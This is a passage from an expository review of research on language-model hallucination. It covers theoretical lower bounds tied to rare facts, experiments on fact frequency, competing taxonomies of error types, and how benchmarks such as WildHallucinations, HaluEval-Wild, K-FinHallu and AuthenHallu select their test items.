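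hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

If U is a million times K, then, with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the new statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

They also return to Kalai and Vempala's bound, which needs unseen statements to be equally common on average as well as equally likely to be true. Without the first condition, the error term in the older bound grows with the number of training documents, and for a large enough corpus the bound gives no information. This leaves open the possibility that more data could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava drop the condition and obtain a bound that does not depend on the size of the corpus:

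hallucination rate ≥ missing mass/(K + 1) − 1/(δU) − miscalibration.

The bound is weak because it divides by K + 1. The division comes from the worst case, in which the model gives a single unseen statement the same probability as each of the K known facts, so the unseen statement receives only 1/(K + 1) of the group's total. With a million possible facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed rate is at most one hallucination in five million outputs. The bound therefore supports the claim that more data alone can't bring the rate to zero, but it's far too small to predict the actual rate.

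Both results assume that a model can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. This isn't so for a model that has learned arithmetic, which can write a correct sum that nobody has printed. Das and Srivastava's main experiment doesn't test how much this assumption matters. They trained simple models, which choose each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges then decided whether each new sentence could be a review. Innovation closely tracked the judges' verdicts, but a sentence can pass as a review without being true. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

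### Abstention and search

These theorems all concern models that have only been pretrained. Further training to make a model helpful and avoid falsehoods can break its calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 was well calibrated before this stage and less so after it. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theorem, since a model can trade calibration for fewer hallucinations. The singleton rate therefore does not set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

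Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would refuse most of what people ask. Real models fall between this program and one that always answers. On SimpleQA, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstained but still gave many wrong answers.

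A model can also look up a rare fact. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of about 14,300 questions about both famous and obscure subjects, built from the database Wikidata and covering 16 kinds of relation. They found that a model's memory was reliable only for popular subjects and that questions about other subjects needed *retrieval*, in which a search system finds relevant text and passes it to the model.

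But search also works less well for rare facts. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several search systems on PopQA. Contriever, which matches questions to passages by meaning, placed a passage containing the answer in its top ten results for 80% of questions about frequent subjects but only 52% of questions about the rarest. BM25, an older keyword method, reached 63% on the rarest, probably because an unusual name is easy to match letter by letter. Training Contriever on extra questions about rare subjects raised its result on the rarest to 75%, which still left a quarter of those questions without the answer in the top ten. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) likewise concludes that retrieval alone does not close the gap. When a search fails, the model again has to guess or abstain, and accuracy-only scoring still rewards guessing.

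### Experiments that set the frequency of facts

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with *bigram models*, which choose each word based only on the one before it. The facts were film records, each with two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

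This agrees with the theorem, which sets the minimum hallucination rate at the singleton rate minus miscalibration. At the top of the range, miscalibration has to account for most of the other 50 points, and Miao and Kearns found that it rose along with the singleton rate. Because they set the frequencies themselves, they could rule out that rare facts are harder for some other reason. But a corpus of fixed size with fewer singletons also contains fewer distinct facts, so part of the improvement may come from having less to learn.

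The theorem also implies that a model could hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating a small random part of the training data, which makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts and more likely to write them. In the bigram models, repeating about 6% of the records halved hallucination in some runs.

They then trained four small models of more modern design on 10,000 invented biographies. At a singleton rate of about 28%, T5-Small hallucinated roughly 40% less when they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8–10%. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about chatbots. T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions also leveled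 off with the late repetition, whereas it kept improving without the repetition.

### Rarity in larger models

Outside researchers can't control how often a fact appears in a commercial model's training text and usually can't even see the text, so they need a substitute measure of rarity. Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call a question long-tail if its subject appears no more than a set number of times. Badhe and colleagues consider low frequency necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and distinguish four kinds of rarity: by language or dialect, by culture or region, by specialist field, and by time.

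A recent fact can be absent from a model's training text yet common in users' questions. For example, the result of an election held after training ended may be one of the things people ask about most that week. Looking for rare facts only among obscure subjects would miss it.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues set the pattern for studies of real models by comparing a model's accuracy on questions with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant subject. They found a strong correlation. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this work with Pythia-12B, whose training text is public. The model's accuracy rose with how often the subject appeared in that text and with how often the particular name used in the question appeared. A model can therefore be less accurate about a well-known person when the user chooses an unusual form of the name.

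Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They measured how common a topic was by the number of published works on it, from 1.2 million on climate change to 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automatic checker scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether its details were correct, and another model judged its relevance. For 16 models of known size, the combined score followed

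quality ≈ σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19),

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. By this formula, a topic with a tenth as many works requires a model about twice as large for the same quality. Size explained 42% of the variation in scores and topic frequency another 18%.

The number of works on a topic reflects both how often a model has seen each one and how many it can choose from. On climate change, a model can list the ten papers it recalls best out of more than a million, while on rural dropout it has to find ten out of 32. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the two. Citation counts for the works that models recalled correctly are better evidence. Larger models recalled less-cited works, with a median of 2,419 citations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama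 model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout, but that gap exaggerates the effect of rarity on its scores. Across all 24 topics, its scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency because it did well on nearly everything. The correlation was positive in 37 of the 38 models, with a median of 0.55, so rarity mattered for most models but was not a useful guide to the best model's errors on this test.

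Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues asked in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) whether models fail on rare facts because they never stored them or because they can't retrieve them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, for each one, gave the models the article's text up to the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model could then supply it. They also asked about the fact without that context, using two phrasings in each of two directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played at a certain club. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly.

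The table compares their results for Gemini 3 Pro with those from two other tests. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scores long answers about subjects of varying popularity. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranks subjects by their number of Wikidata statements and measures what share of a model's claims are correct and how much of the reference material they cover.

| Test and model | Measure | Rare | Popular |
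|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| | Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| | Stored facts recalled with reasoning first | 83.4% | 95.9% |
| *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, GPT-5 | Factuality score | 0.50–0.63 | 0.74–0.88 |
| *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 | Stated facts that are correct | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| | Reference facts covered | 24.2% | 38.7% |

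Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for leading models is now recall, not storage. Some of the difference between storage and recall comes from their definitions, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests but as recalled only if it passes all four. With storage close to 100%, any gap in storage between rare and popular facts would also be hard to see. But the improvement from reasoning is hard to explain unless the model had stored many of the facts it first got wrong. In models built to reason before they answer, reasoning recovered 40–65% of facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20% of facts that were not stored.

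These failures add to those the theorems cover. Kalai and Vempala's bound comes from facts missing from the training text, while nearly all the facts in this test were stored. Counting singletons and subtracting miscalibration therefore doesn't estimate how many stored facts a model will fail to recall.

GPT-5.4's statements about obscure subjects were nearly as accurate as those about popular ones, but they covered much less of the reference material. Some models thus respond to rare subjects largely by leaving things out, which a count of false statements does not measure. Newer models also leave out correct answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), when a question about a long-tail fact had several correct answers, the three strongest models almost always gave at least one but gave all of them only about half the time.

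### Errors that rarity does not predict

A model can miscount the letters in a word no matter how often the word appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets the number right. Kalai and colleagues also list falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time as causes of error. Their inequality about judging answers covers these causes too, because a model that misjudges answers for any reason will also produce wrong ones. But a developer can estimate the misjudgment rate by counting singletons only for arbitrary facts.

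The theory of rare facts also does not cover errors that contradict a supplied document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for these errors, because a model could check its summary against the document and discard any version that conflicts with it.

Even among rare facts, frequency predicts where a model will make errors much better than it predicts what kind of errors they will be. In the study by Smith and colleagues, eight of the nine political science references given by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were the same book with different publication years. Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models more often named a real paper but got the journal or the year wrong. Someone sorting these errors would probably put them into three types, although all of them come from weak recall of scholarly references.

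Kalai and Vempala extend their theorem to several kinds of fact, such as article references and social media posts, each with its own singleton rate. The researcher has to list the kinds, and the theorem gives no estimate for any that are left out.

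## Attempts to list the types of hallucination

Researchers have published many lists of error types. Some have four entries and others 45, and none has become the standard.

### How researchers build a list

One approach is to derive the categories from observed errors. *AgentRx* (2026) did this for failures by AI *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. Annotators read records of the agents' work and briefly described each failure without preset labels, and the categories were based on these descriptions. The annotators kept reading until *theoretical saturation*, the point at which new records stop adding new kinds of failure.

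A list of hallucination types can still be incomplete after annotators reach saturation. If they stop after 50 consecutive records with no new kind, then by the rule of three, up to 6% of further records could still contain one. The records in *AgentRx* also came from only three domains, so records from a fourth could contain new kinds of failure.

The other approach is to start from earlier lists. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) merged categories from previous research into 11 types and called the result comprehensive. To show its coverage, they matched their types to terms in earlier papers, but this check can't reveal a type that those papers hadn't named. They had GPT-4o write errors of each type into correct answers, and two annotators checked a sample of 1,240 against the definitions. About two thirds passed, and the researchers edited the others to fit or dropped them if they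 couldn't, so the test set contains only errors that fit the list.

Xu and colleagues also had to decide by hand which types could occur in which task. Adding information that isn't in the source is an error in a summary, but it is what the user wants from an answer to an open question. So a list made for summaries can't be used unchanged for another task.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists 14 types, sorted by several different criteria. Some types describe how the output relates to the evidence, such as contradicting the input. Others describe the subject (dates), the harm (defamation) or the task (writing code). Cossio classifies the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016 as an error of time, but it fits equally well under factual errors. A count by type would therefore depend on which label the annotator picked. Cossio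 acknowledges that the published taxonomies overlap and that the lack of a unified framework makes benchmarks hard to compare.

### Four schemes side by side

Belikova and Rykov compared the labels that existing benchmarks use. The table shows the labels from four of these benchmarks, grouped by the correspondences Belikova and Rykov describe. RAGTruth covers answers based on supplied documents, FRANK summaries, FAVA-Bench factual errors, and TofuEval summaries of dialogue.

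| Kind of error | RAGTruth | FRANK | FAVA-Bench | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Evident Conflict, Subtle Conflict | – | Contradictory | Contradiction |
| Unsupported addition | Evident Baseless Information, Subtle Baseless Information | Out-of-Article | Invented, Unverifiable | Extrinsic Information |
| Wrong detail | – | Entity, Predicate, Circumstance | Entity, Relation | – |
| Faulty link or inference | – | Coreference, Discourse Link | – | Mis-Referencing, Reasoning Error |
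| Other | – | Grammatical | Subjective | Stating Opinion as Fact, Tense/Modality Error, Nuanced Meaning Shift |

A benchmark with an empty cell may still contain errors of that type under a different label. If a summary of the TechCorp article names the wrong chief executive, the mistake is an Entity error in FAVA-Bench. In RAGTruth, it is a Conflict if the article names the right person and Baseless Information if the article names nobody. Conversely, a RAGTruth Conflict might be an Entity error in FAVA-Bench (a wrong revenue figure) or a Relation error ("beat" expectations instead of "missed").

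Belikova and Rykov call these correspondences many-to-many. Converting one benchmark's counts into another's therefore requires relabeling every error. Combining the schemes would not produce a fuller list, because the same error would appear several times under different names.

### The disputed boundary

Annotators also disagree about whether something is a hallucination at all. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labeled 660 summaries by ten models of the time. An *unwanted* hallucination contradicts the source passage or adds something that is neither in it nor true. A *benign* one clearly goes beyond the passage, but common knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. A *questionable* one is a case where people may reasonably disagree.

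Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On summaries that were either clean or clearly unwanted, alpha was 0.748. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class and benign cases counted as clean. Both figures are from after the annotators discussed their disagreements. When they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

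The ranking of models depends on which types of hallucination are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. When questionable and benign cases were included, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh, while GPT-3.5-Turbo moved from second place to first. These rates are far higher than those for ordinary summaries because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries had caused automatic detectors to disagree.

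*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a narrower definition of hallucination as a confident incorrect response, so "I don't know" never counts. Only 35% of the recent hallucination papers it audited define the term this way.

### How types multiply

The number of types multiplies when a scheme records several properties of each error. HILT, another of the schemes Belikova and Rykov describe, combines two orientations, two relations to the source, three levels of severity and six categories such as numbers, dates and places. If these can occur in any combination, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 types. Distinguishing ten tasks, twenty languages and fifty topics as well would raise the number to 720,000, and a benchmark of 2,000 items could include at most 0.3% of them.

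Most of these combinations don't need their own name. A wrong date in a summary about football is much the same error as a wrong date in a summary about chess, and the same check catches both. But some combinations behave differently. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests whether models invent Persian idioms and proverbs, or accept invented ones as real. Looking up facts doesn't reliably catch these errors, because a proverb isn't a claim about the world. Someone who knows the language has to judge whether people actually say the proverb. A test builder who has never thought about proverbs wouldn't know to pick this combination out of the 720,000.

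### New products, new lists

New kinds of product also bring failures that older lists didn't anticipate. A *deep research agent* takes a question, plans a search, reads what it finds, plans again, and finally writes a long report with citations. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, argue that existing taxonomies don't fully capture what goes wrong along the way. They propose four types:

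- *Grounding* errors are claims that the retrieved sources don't support, or that cite the wrong source.
- *Noise-induced* errors occur when the agent finds relevant evidence and then neglects it.
- *Intent* errors are departures from the request, such as ignoring "full-time" in a search for jobs.
- *Propagation* errors are later steps that build on an earlier hallucination.

The middle two types are hallucinations only in a broad sense of the word. If a user asks for full-time jobs and an agent lists part-time ones, the agent may describe every job accurately and still produce a bad report. A grader who checks only whether each claim is true won't notice the mistake.

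Zhan and colleagues built their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, by running two open-source agents on questions from three existing test sets and keeping the 75 questions with the highest average scores across the four types of hallucination. They then altered 25 solvable questions so that no answer could meet all the conditions. Across the six agents tested, the share of claims that cited the wrong source ranged from 7% to 21%. Propagation was rare, affecting between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned steps in the five agents whose planning was visible. Google's Gemini agent never recognized that an altered question had no answer. Salesforce's agent recognized this for 80% of the altered questions, but got none of the 25 comparable answerable questions right.

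These figures describe a stress test and are not estimates of prevalence. The selection also favors the four types already on the list, because a question that provoked a fifth type but scored low on those four would have been left out of the benchmark. And researchers can count a type only if its traces are visible. They could not score the sixth agent, xAI's Grok, for intent or propagation errors because it doesn't show its planning.

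Other researchers have sorted the failures of similar agents quite differently. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) uses two levels of categories, which include failing to understand requirements and failing to verify. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists 45 patterns of failure in agents that carry out whole research projects. Its audit recorded 12,712 instances of these patterns, with one pattern appearing only once and another only three times.

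### Testing a list fixed in advance

*K-FinHallu*, the benchmark of Korean financial conversations, partly tests a list of hallucination types drawn up beforehand. The list divides five types by whether the documents given to the model contain the answer. If they do, the model can contradict them, add something unverifiable, answer a different question (*irrelevance*), or refuse to answer (*false refusal*). If they don't, the error is to answer anyway (*false acceptance*).

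All five types occurred when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered freely, but 247 of the 282 hallucinations in their 808 responses were false refusals or false acceptances. The researchers therefore built the test set by inserting errors into correct conversations. They also reported errors made by a deployed financial chatbot.

| Type | GPT-4o, answering freely | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering freely | Deployed chatbot | Constructed test set |
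|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 9 | 10 | 45 | 158 |
| Unverifiable | 4 | 9 | 82 | 78 |
| Irrelevance | 1 | 2 | 21 | 77 |
| False refusal | 186 | 3 | 11 | 52 |
| False acceptance | 14 | 44 | 65 | 39 |
| Total | 214 | 68 | 224 | 404 |

Given the same questions and documents, GPT-4o failed mostly by refusing when it should have answered, and Gemini failed mostly by answering when it should have refused. If refusals don't count as hallucinations, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* proposes, the hallucination rate falls from 35% of the 808 responses to 12%, because 189 of the responses were false refusals.

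Constructing errors provides enough cases of each type to measure how well a detector performs on it. With only three natural cases of irrelevance, a detector could only score 0, a third, two thirds or 100%. Having 77 cases gives a more precise estimate of its performance.

But any overall score then depends on the proportions of each type that the builders chose. Llama-3.3-70B, tested as a detector, correctly labeled none of the 52 false refusals and 68% of the hallucinations of the other four types, or 59% of all the hallucinated items. If those success rates held elsewhere, it would correctly label 65% of the deployed chatbot's hallucinations and only 9% of GPT-4o's.

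Errors with the same label also differ depending on which model wrote them. GPT-5 detected 82% of the irrelevance errors written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's errors tended to be off topic, which is easy to spot, while Gemini's used a nearby detail from the same document, such as the date a regulation took effect when the question was about when monitoring began.

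The figures from the deployed chatbot come from 2,265 responses. Human assessors flagged 960 as errors, and experts inspected 434 of these in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Applying the same proportion to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% across all responses. This assumes that the other flagged responses were like the inspected ones and that the assessors flagged every hallucination. False refusals made up two thirds of the hallucinations in the free-answer trial but only 5% here.

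*K-FinHallu* treats the appearance of all five types in deployment as support for its taxonomy. This shows that each type occurs in practice, but not that the list is complete, because the results sort every confirmed hallucination into one of the five. A correct statement attributed to the wrong document, which Zhan and colleagues count separately, would have to be assigned to one of the five or labelled faithful. The Good-Turing estimate can't establish completeness either, since it is zero for any list whose few broad types all appear repeatedly, as they do here.

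The flagged errors also included answers based on outdated documents. Such an answer can match its document and still give a customer the wrong interest rate. A list that defines errors only by their relation to the documents has no category for this error.

### Rare types on a longer list

A longer list of types leaves fewer examples of each. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to find and classify errors in answers about images, using 12 types from an earlier benchmark. Of the 141,156 marked errors in its training set, about a quarter are misidentified objects and 0.34% are misunderstandings of the question.

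The test set contains only seven misunderstandings. The larger HalluScope model and Gemini 3 Pro both had an F1 score of 0 for these, where 100 means finding every case with no false alarms. These scores are unreliable because a detector that recognized a third of such errors would still miss all seven about 6% of the time. Poor results also have causes other than rarity. On calculation errors, the same HalluScope model scored 15.8 and GPT-5 scored 63.7, a gap that Jin and colleagues attribute to the stronger reasoning of larger models.

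The 12 types were also hard to apply consistently. Three annotators each checked 100 samples and judged 76–80% of them correctly labeled, but any two annotators agreed on only 66–76%. They usually agreed that a passage was wrong but disagreed about the type, such as whether a wrong number was a misreading or a miscalculation.

Gemini 3 Pro supplied the original labels, some of which were not on the official list. More than 80 rules converted such labels into official ones, for example changing "Factual_Error" to "Knowledge_Error". Jin and colleagues discarded any sample with a label they could not convert, such as "Unknown". That is reasonable for training a classifier, but it removes the samples most likely to reveal a thirteenth type.

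### What a catch-all category tells a developer

Short lists of hallucination types have several advantages. They can cover every future error, because a claim is either supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or neither. Liu and colleagues go further and define all hallucinations as inaccurate modeling of a reference "world", which may be a document or a body of facts. They argue that this single definition gives researchers a common language for comparing benchmarks. Each broad category also contains more cases, and the disagreements over HalluScope's labels suggest that people apply broad categories more consistently. Three categories may be enough for someone deciding which of two models contradicts its sources less often.

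A developer who wants to fix the errors needs more detail than a broad category gives. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures by agents and sorted them by what had gone wrong into 536 groups. In one group, agents keep researching until the run ends and never create the file they were asked for. The broad category "instruction violation" contained 107 of the groups, and "verification failure" contained another 102. The exact numbers depend on how finely the method splits failures, and many of these failures aren't hallucinations. Still, a developer who learns only that instruction violations have risen has about a hundred possible faults to investigate.

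Experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that telling a model the type of each error helps it a little in correcting its answers. They gave a model four rounds of feedback on 733 questions about images, of which it had answered 68.8% correctly. Accuracy rose to 76.8% when the feedback said only that an answer was wrong, and to 77.6% when it marked the faulty passages. Adding the type of each error raised accuracy to 79.4%, and explaining what was wrong and how to correct it raised it to 81.2%. The type labels therefore added about 13 correct answers, and the explanations added about as many again.

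Adding an "other" category makes any list exhaustive. The label doesn't show what to fix, but the category's size can indicate how well the list fits. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) applied an existing set of labels to 17,409 failed steps by research agents and similar systems. Agents built on general-purpose frameworks had a noticeable share of "uncategorized" failures, a sign that the borrowed list fitted them less well. Benchmark builders often remove this evidence, as HaluEval-Wild did when it left out the user queries it had sorted into "Other Types". If they kept and reread such cases, they could find types missing from the list, provided the graders had recognized the errors.

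## Test items drawn from encyclopedias, the web and chat logs

Many tests of factual accuracy start with Wikipedia because it supplies both questions and answers that a grader can check. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, has a model write short biographies of 500 people, splits each biography into separate claims and checks whether the person's Wikipedia article supports each claim.

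Users also ask about driving schools, craft beers and software add-ons that no encyclopedia covers, so benchmark builders have turned to chat logs and the wider web. These sources are closer to what people ask, but builders still discard most of what they collect, including much of the rarest material.

### Names that Wikipedia lacks

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) takes its test items from WildChat, a public log of a million conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract proper nouns from users' English messages and GPT-4o to check the results. They then searched Google for each name and saved the text of up to ten web pages as reference material. The final set has about 7,900 names, from Nigeria and the Vietnam War to Jeyam Driving School and Lunatic Fridge IPA. For 52% of them, the reference material contained no Wikipedia page. Wikipedia covered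 science and history best and was weaker on new or niche subjects.

WildHallucinations asked 15 models for a paragraph about each name, which produced 118,785 responses. As in FActScore, software split each response into claims and checked them, but against the saved web pages. The main score is the average share of claims that the pages support, excluding responses in which the model abstained. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not describe current models.

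| Supported claims (%) | People | Finance | Geography | Computing | All names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.1 | 89.4 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 81.6 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 75.1 |

For most models, people were the hardest subject. Claude 3 Haiku came first partly because it abstained on 27% of the names. On the 5,891 names that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o came first, with 95.1% of its claims supported to Haiku's 93.7%. Under a stricter score, a response counts only if every claim in it is supported, and GPT-4o's responses on those same names met this standard only 39.7% of the time.

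Zhao and colleagues used the stricter score to compare eight models on names with and without a Wikipedia page. All eight did worse on names without one, including two that could search the web. They measured a name's rarity by its *perplexity*, which here is how improbable the name is, as calculated with the model Llama-3-8B. Models that couldn't search did markedly worse on rarer names, and the effect was smaller for those that could. Perplexity is a rough measure of rarity because it reflects how predictable a name is rather than how much people have written about its owner, so an obscure business with an ordinary name can be counted as common.

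Some of the gap between names with and without a Wikipedia page may come from the grading. When the researchers reread the claims marked unsupported in three models' responses about 50 names, they found that 19–27% weren't mistakes. In some cases the automatic checker had failed to find the relevant passage. If there is little about a name on the web, the checker has less to find, so it may reject more true claims. The reread sample doesn't show whether the checker rejected true claims more often for names without a Wikipedia page.

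The researchers removed two groups of names before testing any models. They used GPT-4o to filter out names with more than one meaning. This excludes a dentist who shares a name with a footballer, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether models mix up two people. They also dropped names for which no usable web page remained after they had excluded dead links, paywalled pages and seven large sites that often require a login, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Reddit. A bakery whose only web presence is a Facebook page therefore can't appear in the benchmark. A user might well ask about the dentist or the bakery, and a model could easily get either wrong. The results on rare names therefore apply only to unambiguous names documented on the open web.

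The benchmark also keeps the names that users mentioned but not their requests. Someone who mentioned a company may have wanted a cover letter or a comparison of prices. Every model received the same request for a paragraph of facts, so the score doesn't reflect errors that arise only in letters or comparisons.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

In *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) kept users' actual requests, which they took from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Most of the requests were of little use for testing, and checking every conversation by hand for hallucinations would have been too slow, so they looked for a quick way to identify difficult questions.

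The researchers looked for difficult queries by searching ChatGPT's replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI language model", which often appeared in its answers to hard questions. The search yielded 4,270 queries, and the researchers added 4,270 others chosen at random. They then trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to tell the two groups apart, so that it could also recognize difficult queries whose replies lacked the exact phrases. It was right 81.4% of the time on examples it hadn't trained on, and it selected 8,067 queries from the whole collection.

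An apology is an imperfect sign of hallucination because it usually accompanies a refusal or a warning, while a typical hallucination is a confident answer without an apology. If ChatGPT confidently gave a wrong date for a minor battle, the classifier would select the question only if it resembled others that had drawn an apology. The method is good at finding requests for live information, images or forbidden content, but much less suited to finding ordinary questions with confident wrong answers.

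GPT-4 then sorted the 8,067 queries into five types: requests for information outside the model's training data, complex reasoning, inappropriate content, requests that need images or sound, and confused or mistaken questions. These are types of request, not types of error. Two experts checked the sorting. The researchers also gave the queries to Alpaca, a weak early model, and kept only those on which it hallucinated, until they had 100 of each type.

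| Hallucination rate (%) | Outside information | Complex reasoning | Inappropriate content | Images or sound | Confused questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14 | 33 | 25 | 9 | 12 | 18.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26 | 60 | 28 | 41 | 22 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 54 | 73 | 58 | 65 | 33 | 56.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 64 | 83 | 35 | 71 | 49 | 60.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99.2 |

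Alpaca's 99.2% is an artifact of the filter. The other averages depend on the choice of 100 queries of each type. With a different mix, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average could have been anything from 22% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark of challenging queries may not reflect everyday use.

The Alpaca filter also removes any question that a weak model answers correctly and a stronger one gets wrong. Llama-2-Chat 70B, for example, hallucinated more often than the 7B version, so it must have hallucinated on some queries where the smaller model did not. A developer checking where a new model has become worse would want to keep these questions.

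Queries that fitted none of the five types went into a sixth group, "Other Types", which Zhu and colleagues published but left out of the scores.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trivia+, a benchmark that tests automatic detectors on answers based on supplied documents. To find errors, the researchers gave a large commercial model questions from five existing datasets and kept those where its answer shared almost no words with the reference answer, assuming that such answers are more often wrong. Two other models then answered the same questions. In the finished benchmark, 35% of the 3,224 answers contained hallucinations. The filter was meant to raise this share, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common hallucinations are.

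Chen and colleagues admit that their filter may under-represent subtle errors. It excludes answers that overlap too much with the reference, such as one that repeats it almost word for word but changes one figure. But they found that detectors performed about equally well on answers with more and less overlap, which suggests that the filter didn't make the benchmark much easier.

Errors that models make unprompted are far harder to detect than false answers they are told to write, as in an earlier benchmark called HaluEval. When the researchers trained a detector on each benchmark, it scored 0.996 on HaluEval's deliberate errors, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.66–0.67 on two benchmarks of unprompted errors. This is a good reason to search for unprompted errors, even with a filter that misses some of them, although deliberate errors would require no search.

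### Conversations chosen because they are typical

A benchmark builder who wants to know what usually goes wrong might prefer typical conversations to hard ones. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) takes this approach with its benchmark, AuthenHallu. Unlike the benchmarks built from WildChat and ShareGPT, AuthenHallu uses the models' original answers as well as the users' questions, so its errors are ones that models made in real conversations.

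Ren and colleagues started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations from 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, with each question 3 to 156 words long. They removed unsafe content, duplicates, incomplete conversations and any in which the log's publishers had redacted personal details such as names. About 48,000 remained.

Software then converted each question into a list of numbers, giving questions with similar meanings similar lists, and grouped the questions into clusters. The researchers dropped the clusters that were mainly about writing stories or code, because such output is hard to judge objectively. That left about 25,600 conversations in 24 clusters. They selected 400 conversations, drawing from each cluster in proportion to its size and choosing those nearest its centre.

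This last step keeps the balance between topics but removes much of the variety within each one. From one cluster of 2,062 conversations, the researchers took the 32 nearest the centre. Unusual requests tend to lie farther out because they are unlike the others. Suppose that about 20 conversations, or 1% of the cluster, involved an unusual request, and that all of them lay in the outer half. Selecting the conversations nearest the centre would miss all 20 until the sample included more than half of the cluster. A random draw of 32 would have about a 27% chance of including at least one, and a draw of 64 nearly a 50% chance.

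Sampling from the centres also underestimates the error rate for the whole cluster if unusual questions cause more errors than typical ones. The sample that Ren and colleagues call representative covers the main topics reasonably well, but it doesn't represent the tail of unusual questions within them.

They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. Of these, 157 contradicted known facts, 85 conflicted with what the user had asked or supplied, and 9 were inconsistent with the conversation or with themselves. The rate was 60% for both mathematics questions and questions about dates and times, 36% for medical questions, and zero for six topics, most of them greetings, jokes and small talk.

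These rates are also out of date. The answers came from 25 models that were available in 2023, and 46% of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the website's default. Only five of the 400 conversations were with GPT-4. The benchmark is still useful for testing detectors because it contains real errors from real conversations, but the 31.4% rate doesn't indicate how often a current model hallucinates.

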